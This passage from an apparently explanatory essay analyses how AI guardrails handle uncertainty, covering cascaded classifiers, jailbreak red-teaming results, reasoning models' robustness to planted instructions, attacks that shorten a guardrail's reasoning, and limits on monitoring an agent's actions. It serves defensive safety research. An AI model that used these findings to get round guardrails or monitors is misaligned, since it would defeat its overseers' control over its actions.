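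Two experiments show what V responds to. In one, the researchers trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to make true statements about digits of π. They sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits and scored each statement by p ÷ p′. This score is 1 when the model gains nothing from cheating, and would be 0.05 for the script. The share of false statements was generally slightly lower than 1 minus the score, as the theory predicts. Filtering by the score let the model make more statements with fewer errors than several common alternatives did, including filtering by the model's own probabilities. Some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few reached 10,000 or more after a garbled first response.

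In the other experiment, a model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, routes that might cross it received low scores, and a filter based on those scores chose safe routes.

The method flagged both the digits of π, which are fixed by mathematics, and the position of the patch, which was missing from the model's observations. It therefore separates chance from fixed facts, but not missing data from missing computation. To separate those two, the guardrail would have to combine the method with a question about the target. The table shows what a well-trained predictor should return in each case.

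| Case | Harm estimate | Harm in both of two attempts | Probability that the target is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms at the old site | 5% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Storms at the new site, log used | 5% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Storms at the new site, log not used | 11% | 2% | 51% |
| Restarts with the untested battery | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Runs of the untraced script | 5% | 5% | 95% |

Pairs of independent outcomes are also hard to collect for the harms that matter most. Developers can run a script on two disposable machines, but they cannot run two trials of an AI system escaping human control.

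### Error predictors and ensembles

Developers could train a second model to predict the first model's errors. *DEUP* (2021), short for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction", does this using the first model's errors on cases outside its training set. It then subtracts an estimate of the error due to chance and treats the rest as lack of knowledge.

The error predictor would return the same expected squared error, 0.0475, for the storm and the script. The method can separate them only if the estimate of chance is already right, at 0.0475 for the storm and 0 for the script. *DEUP* allows users who only need to rank cases to assume that chance is about equally large everywhere, but that assumption would make these two cases look the same.

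Pairs of outcomes could supply the missing estimate. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier work by Lahlou and colleagues that predicts the squared difference between two outcomes. Half the average squared difference estimates the variance due to chance. This is 0 for the script, because two runs never differ, and 0.0475 for the storm, because two storms differ 9.5% of the time. Subtracting this variance from the total uncertainty would still leave the battery grouped with the script.

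An error predictor would suit a guardrail better if it were trained to predict the squared difference between the harm predictor's quick estimate and its finished one. Developers could collect both estimates on questions they can finish computing. The error predictor should then return zero for the storm and the battery, and 0.0475 for the script. It is unclear how well it would extend to questions that nobody can finish.

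Another common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Johnson and colleagues compared an ensemble of eight networks with their own method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who would choose each label. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels, so that the networks were more likely to miss patterns in the images.

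| Method | Predicted squared error, original task | Actual | Predicted squared error, harder task | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Better of the two pair-trained models | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled, but the disagreement among its networks did not change. This is a serious weakness for a guardrail, because networks of the same design tend to have trouble with the same calculations. If eight predictors all fail to trace a script and all return 5%, their disagreement is zero, as it is for the storm.

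### Objections to the usual two categories

Most of this research divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, and unfinished computation fits neither category well. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities, and says epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grows. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly states that uncertainty about a model's parameters vanishes with unlimited data if the model is well specified.

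The uncertainty about whether the script deletes the backups is not aleatoric under the first of *JUCAL*'s definitions, because someone who knew the true probabilities would know the answer. But more data may not reduce it. A predictor that cannot trace scripts could be given the outcomes of a million others and still return 5% for this one.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two categories leave something out even when computation is not an issue. It constructs a yes-or-no case with no chance in it, where no amount of data of the kind found in deployment reduces the uncertainty but a single observation of another kind removes it. In the battery example, records of other batteries from the batch will never show whether this one is defective, but one test will. The paper concludes that calling uncertainty reducible requires specifying how someone would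 try to reduce it. The same reasoning extends to computation, which is another way of reducing uncertainty.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that the widely used practical methods for separating chance from a model's ignorance are "fundamentally incomplete". If a model is biased, so that it systematically misses part of the pattern, these methods overstate chance and understate ignorance. Each method also captures only some of the ways a trained model could have turned out differently. Jiménez and colleagues would accept such estimates in high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand the limitations and developers acknowledge them. For a guardrail, the bias problem is more worrying, because an operator who mistakes the model's ignorance for chance has no reason to compute further.

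The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still has defenders. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning. The objections do not show that the distinction is useless, but a guardrail has to identify what would remove the uncertainty, and the label "epistemic" applies both when that is new evidence, such as a battery test, and when it is more computation, such as tracing a script.

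### When a fixed answer looks random

There is also a limit that better training cannot remove. Suppose each script runs a long scrambling calculation on its own text and deletes the backups if the result falls in a certain 5% of the possible values. The text determines the outcome, but if the scrambling is good enough, an observer without time to finish the calculation can find no pattern in which scripts are harmful.

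*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation using ideas from cryptography. In its example, an outcome is certain to occur in half of all cases and certain not to occur in the other half, but no efficient observer can tell which are which, so the best feasible prediction is 50% for every case. If a fair coin toss decided each outcome instead, the observer would not notice the change.

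Their definition uses a set of testers. Each tester sees a case with an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predictor's probability. The predictor passes if, for every tester A in the set,

|P(A accepts a real outcome) − P(A accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

Dwork and colleagues prove that a fairly small predictor can always pass when the testers see only cases, outcomes and scores. Its size grows in proportion to the size of the testers and to 1 ÷ ε², and does not depend on how complicated the real process is. A predictor can therefore pass a whole set of such tests without finishing the calculation behind the outcomes.

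Dwork and colleagues also consider testers that can query the predictor about cases of their choice or read its code. These testers are harder to satisfy, and under plausible assumptions about computation, the predictor may have to be far larger than the testers. The researchers see this as a reason to let auditors query a risk-scoring system directly instead of giving them only its past predictions.

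Comparing pairs of outcomes gets around part of the limit. An observer who runs each scrambling script on two machines will find that the results always match, and can conclude that chance plays no role when the scripts run. But the results would also match for a second batch of scripts that each read a hidden setting, chosen at random for each script. If the observer cannot finish the scrambling calculation, no comparison of outcomes will show which batch depends on the visible text and which depends on the hidden setting.

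*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a way to describe this difference using a time limit. The method is to find the program that gives the shortest description of some data while running within the limit. The program's length measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find, and the extra bits needed to describe the data measure what still looks random. For 1,000 untraced scripts with a 5% harm rate, the outcomes look like about 286 bits of randomness. With enough time to trace every script, that falls to zero. For 1,000 storms at the old site, it stays at about 286 bits whatever the time limit. The drop in apparent randomness between a short limit and a long one measures how much of the uncertainty is computational, but finding it requires doing the longer calculation.

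A predictor that can't work out an outcome may still be able to tell whether the data determine it, if it knows how the outcome comes about. If a script uses no clock, network connection or random numbers, and the data include every file it reads, the predictor can conclude without tracing the script that the data determine what it does. A program's inputs are often easy to list, but nobody could list all the inputs to a plan that depends on what many people do over several months. Uncertainty about such a plan probably combines chance, missing data and unfinished computation in unknown proportions.

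## What should a guardrail do before its computation is finished?

A guardrail often has to respond before it is clear how much of its uncertainty further computation would remove. It can act on its current estimate, block the action, keep computing, or refer the case to a person or a stronger checker. The best choice depends on how bad the harm, a refusal or a delay would be, and on how likely more computation is to resolve the case.

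### The cost of each response

Suppose a guardrail gives an action a 5% probability of harm. Harm would be a loss of 1,000 units, blocking the action a loss of 1, and further thought a loss of 0.1. The expected loss from approving the action is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, while the loss from blocking it is only 1. A guardrail that can only approve or block should therefore block both the storm restart and the untraced script.

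Further computation makes a difference for the script. After a complete trace, the guardrail approves the script 95% of the time and blocks it 5% of the time, so the average loss is 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15. At the old site, further computation about the storm leaves the estimate at 5%, so the guardrail still blocks the restart and the loss is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1.

The table adds a stronger checker that costs 0.5 and always finds the answer if the data contain it.

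| Response to a 5% score | Untraced script | Storm restart at the old site |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 50 | 50 |
| Block | 1 | 1 |
| Compute further, then decide | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Hand over to the stronger checker | 0.55 | 1.5 |

The guardrail may not know which kind of case it has. Let q be the probability that further thought settles the case in time, and suppose the guardrail blocks if it does not. The average cost is

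0.1 + q × 0.05 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1.1 − 0.95q.

This is below 1, the loss from blocking at once, if q is above 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 11%. Thinking is therefore worthwhile even if it fails in most cases, so tests for computational uncertainty don't have to be very accurate to be useful here.

The 11% figure depends on the penalties assigned to harm, blocking and thinking. If the penalty for harm were only 10, the average penalty for approving would be 0.5, and thinking would have to succeed more than 22% of the time to be worthwhile. If the penalty for harm stayed at its original value but the penalty for thinking were as large as the one for blocking, thinking would never be worthwhile.

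Wrong answers matter much more than unfinished ones. Suppose the trace always finishes but wrongly clears a share m of the harmful scripts. The average loss is then about 0.15 + 50m, which exceeds the loss from blocking if m is above 1.7%. Blocking at once is therefore better than running a trace that always finishes but misses one harmful script in 50, even though it is worse than running a reliable trace that finishes only one time in five.

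### The value of computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to compute and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it, centered on the value of computation, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and other work. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this value as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. When no available computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act.

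For the script, the best decision without further thought has an expected loss of 1. A trace lowers that to 0.05, an improvement of 0.95. Subtracting 0.1 for the thinking itself gives the trace a value of 0.85. For the storm, thinking doesn't improve the decision, so the value of thinking is −0.1.

The value of computation is hard to calculate because "continuing optimally" covers every later computation too. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes it as intractable in general and mentions the common shortcut of assuming that the system will stop after the next step.

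This shortcut can fail badly on the 400-line script whose harmful command could be on any line. Suppose reading each 100 lines carries a penalty of 0.025. The estimated probability of harm falls from 5% to 3.8% after 100 harmless lines, and to 1.3% after 300. Under these assumptions, the guardrail should block anything above 0.1%, so reading the first 100 lines cannot change its decision. A guardrail that considers only the next 100 lines would therefore stop before reading anything, although reading the whole script has a value of at least 0.85.

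*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) notes the same weakness, but in its experiments, looking several steps ahead performed poorly because prediction errors accumulated. A guardrail could sometimes avoid both problems by treating a complete trace as one computation, if it can predict how long the trace will take.

Deciding how much to think also uses resources. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz, 2021) studies how to divide limited resources between this planning and the main task. If a trace uses 0.1 units and the guardrail uses another 0.1 deciding whether to run it, the total doubles. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman applied the expected value of computation to a high-stakes medical problem. They used incomplete information about the progress of the reasoning to decide how long to continue it. *Rational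 Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's formula to language models.

### Two cut-offs instead of one

A classifier with a reject option can decline to decide. A guardrail with this option uses two cut-offs. It approves actions that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest for more work.

The losses from each choice determine where the cut-offs should be. For an action with harm probability p, the expected loss is 1,000p from approving, 1 from blocking, and 0.1 + p from further thought that is certain to settle the case. Approving therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.01%, blocking when p is above 90%, and thinking in between. The range for thinking is lopsided because a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal. A range centred on 50%, such as 30% to 70%, makes sense only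 if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad.

These cut-offs also assume that thinking can settle the case. Thinking cannot settle the storm case, so a guardrail with this information would use a single cut-off of 0.1%. The score alone is not enough to determine whether to use the single cut-off or the others.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a classifier with two thresholds. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, scores every case. A language model that takes more compute to run then examines the cases that score between the thresholds. Developers can control the extra compute by changing how many cases fall in that range.

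### Cascades in use

A cascade screens everything with a check that takes little compute and sends some cases to a classifier that takes more. In one of the most detailed published tests, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of protecting Claude models against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

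The oldest system checks prompts and responses separately. An exchange classifier reads each response together with its prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise but uses more compute. The other two systems are cascades. To test them, people tried to find jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

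| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the system that uses the least compute, a probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic measured the system's refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning in December 2025. An earlier version of the safeguards had refused 0.38% of traffic.

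The cascade without a probe reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, but not all of that came from the cascade design. The updated second classifier alone accounted for a factor of three.

The security comparison is less certain because testers found few high-risk vulnerabilities. They found 13 in the oldest system, two in the exchange classifier, five in the first cascade and one in the cascade with the probe. One success in about 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the oldest system's rate. The researchers also changed the test questions and rewards between some tests. Experts outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

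The traffic figures measure how often the system refuses, but not how many harmful exchanges the probe let through. To limit such misses in the earlier cascade, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They could accept many false alarms from the first classifier because its alarms led to a closer check, not directly to a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave better protection than either alone. On a collection of about 7,000 past attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

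Escalating a request to a slower model is not always worthwhile. *CT0* (2026) tested a fast classifier on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all written to look misleading. With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier caught 95.5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 16.2% of the harmless ones, taking about 8 milliseconds per request. A cascade that sent scores between 0.3 and 0.7, about 34% of the requests, to a slower language model caught 94.4% and wrongly flagged 14.8%. The cascade therefore flagged about three fewer harmless requests than the classifier alone, but missed about 22 more harmful ones.

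Running several guards on every case is another way to use more computation. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a small guard with 86 million parameters reduced successful attacks by 54% and lowered the system's utility by 0.8%. Three guards together reduced them by 94.2% and lowered utility by 9.9%. Adding a fourth raised these figures to 95.4% and 11.5%.

### Mistakes that never reach the stronger check

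A cascade can correct the faster classifier's mistake only if that classifier sends the case to the slower model. In the *CT0* test, the cascade missed about 112 harmful requests, and about 90 of those passed without further examination because they scored below 0.2. In a smaller sample, the slower model alone caught 96.7% of harmful requests, with the same false-alarm rate as the cascade.

The predictor that skimmed 1,000 scripts scored every script at 1% or 99%, and 20 of the 960 it scored at 1% were harmful. A cascade that escalated scores between 30% and 70% would escalate none of the scripts. Using the losses assigned above, the 20 missed harms would result in an average loss of 20 per script, compared with 1 per script for blocking everything.

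Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.01% would catch these cases, but it would also send 960 scripts for a full trace. The wider range would still miss some harmful scripts if the predictor scored them at practically zero, as some reasoning guards do.

An operator could also send a random sample of confidently approved cases to the stronger checker. Auditing 100 of the 960 scripts would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 20 harmful ones. Finding one would show that the predictor is unreliable, but the audit would catch only about two of the 20.

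### Whether reasoning is worth its cost

A guard can use more computation by writing out its reasoning, but earlier tests showed that this often adds confidence without correcting mistakes. Na also found that a reasoning guard with over a billion parameters used about 100 times as much computation as a 395-million-parameter classifier that returned only labels, yet had a slightly lower average F1 score on public benchmarks (82.05 versus 82.90).

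When Na set the thresholds to allow 1% false alarms, the smaller classifier caught 44.8% of harmful texts and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Some of the difference may come from the smaller classifier's newer pretraining, so Na relies mainly on comparisons that change only whether the model reasons. On one base model, removing the reasoning raised the F1 score from 72.97 to 80.02. Na treats that result only as supporting evidence, because this type of model may have particular trouble writing out a verdict.

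Na read the guard's internal activations as it reasoned to see when it reached its decision. Its confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the verdict. In a later test of a guard that also reads images, Na found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of the reasoning and whether the answer was right. Repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text. The reasoning guard's overall advantage came from image-only cases, where the main difficulty seems to be recognising what the image shows.

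Chegini and colleagues tested a reasoning classifier that missed 23% of harmful cases and flagged about 15% of safe texts. If 5% of cases are harmful, blocking everything becomes the better choice once the miss rate exceeds 1.7%, given the error weights above, and this classifier's miss rate is far higher. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning recovered much of the benefit of both modes. They also found that a model's stated confidence was a poor basis for a strict threshold. On several datasets, it caught no harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, whereas the probability the model assigned to the verdict word worked much better.

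These results concern short texts and guards trained to write out their reasoning. Na did not test guards that run code or look things up, as a guardrail would to trace a script.

### More computation under attack

Other studies test whether a language model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer. The models in these studies answer users rather than check an agent, but the results suggest which questions benefit from extra computation.

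In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could think. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text added, more thinking usually lowered the attack success rate, in many cases to nearly zero. On requests for help with misuse, more thinking made little difference. People often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules, and an automated attacker could usually find a way to phrase the request so that it looked acceptable.

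Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models with limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. As the limit rose, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. But refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests may be too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help much.

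These findings fit the contrast between the script and the storm, since reasoning is most useful when the input and the rules determine the answer. Even then, a weak guardrail may gain the least from reasoning longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra computation adds most to models that are already robust, especially when an attack resembles their training data.

An attacker may also try to make the system think less. Zaremba and colleagues demonstrated such an attack and pointed out that operators can detect it by watching for unusually short reasoning. The agent should therefore have no influence over how long the guardrail thinks.

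A guardrail should probably not show the agent its reasoning either. When Wu and colleagues checked a model's reasoning for forbidden material, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something an attacker can use, even if the final answer is safe.

### When waiting and blocking do harm

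The loss of 1 assigned to blocking is reasonable only if not taking the action does little harm. It would be far too low for the overheating server, where a shutdown lowers the chance of damage from 30% to 10%. If harm counts as a loss of 1,000, blocking the shutdown adds 200 to the expected loss.

Longer computation can also increase the expected loss. If the risk of damage rises by one percentage point a minute while computation continues, each minute of delay adds 10 to the expected loss, 100 times the figure used for thinking in the earlier example. Na notes that a robot's guardrail may need to answer within a single step of the robot's control loop, and a chain of about 100 reasoning steps can miss that deadline.

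A safe default, such as the server's pre-approved shutdown procedure, can reduce both problems. Bengio and colleagues allow a withheld answer to trigger such a fallback, and the guardrail could then keep examining a more complicated repair.

Blocking information can also do harm. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that a refusal may withhold a warning, a remedy or evidence that the policy itself is faulty. In one of their examples, a security tool excludes an unfamiliar approach that someone needs in order to recognise a vulnerability. They present this as a possibility, not as a finding about a particular system. Because it is possible, an operator cannot assume that blocking more always makes a system safer.

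Referring a case to a person delays the decision, and reviewers have limited time. If a guardrail checks 10,000 actions a day and refers 5.5% of them, reviewers receive 550 cases. At five minutes each, that is about 46 hours of work a day. Hurried reviewers will make mistakes. Using the values above, with each review counted as a loss of 0.5, review is worse than blocking if reviewers miss more than 0.9% of harmful scripts. Amer and colleagues say that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question a decision. A person who lacks these and approves every case does not provide meaningful oversight.

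### Policies that no algorithm can enforce perfectly

Some policies can't be enforced without error, however much computation a guardrail uses. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as an algorithm that always returns either "block" or "pass". An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They assume the guarded AI system can produce every finite string of text. Under this assumption, their main theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given string is forbidden.

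If an algorithm can decide the policy for any string, developers can use it as the guard. Conversely, they can use an exact guard to decide the policy for any string. They search through the system's prompts and random choices until the system produces that string, then run the guard on the result. The search always ends because every string is a possible output.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could in principle list and correct them all, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that never passes a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

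Whether a program will ever do something harmful is undecidable in general. For any program, someone could write a second one that runs the first without letting it affect anything else, then deletes the backups if the first halts. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program halts. Running a program for long enough will reveal a harmful action if there is one, but if none has appeared, the guardrail may never be able to conclude that the program is safe.

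The theorem follows from classic results in computability, and Amer and colleagues state its limits. It does not apply if the AI system's outputs have a maximum length, because the set of possible outputs is then finite and an exact guard exists in principle. However, if the policy is undecidable, no general algorithm can construct that guard from the length limit. The theorem also does not apply to programs that always finish within a time that can be calculated from their text, because a guard can run them. The maintenance script is probably in this group, and an operator can add other scripts to it by having the machine stop every script after a fixed time, such as ten minutes.

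The theorem doesn't show that guardrails make many mistakes in practice. For any fixed probability distribution over outputs, there is a guard that never passes a forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. It passes only the permitted outputs in a finite set that covers nearly all the probability. Building this guard requires knowing which outputs in the set are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can work this out for every such set.

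A low average error is less reassuring when an adversary chooses the outputs. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed and each success causes a loss of 1,000, the average loss is at least 0.1 per use, even if the guard never fails in ordinary use.

Amer and colleagues point out that a guardrail can also avoid the impossibility result by checking a program's actions as it runs instead of judging its text beforehand. If developers can list the harmful actions, and a monitor sees every action and can stop it in time, the monitor can block exactly the actions on the list. For the script, it could block any command that deletes the backups without having predicted that command. This does not work when the harm depends on the content of an otherwise ordinary action, such as writing a file that another machine will later run as a program.
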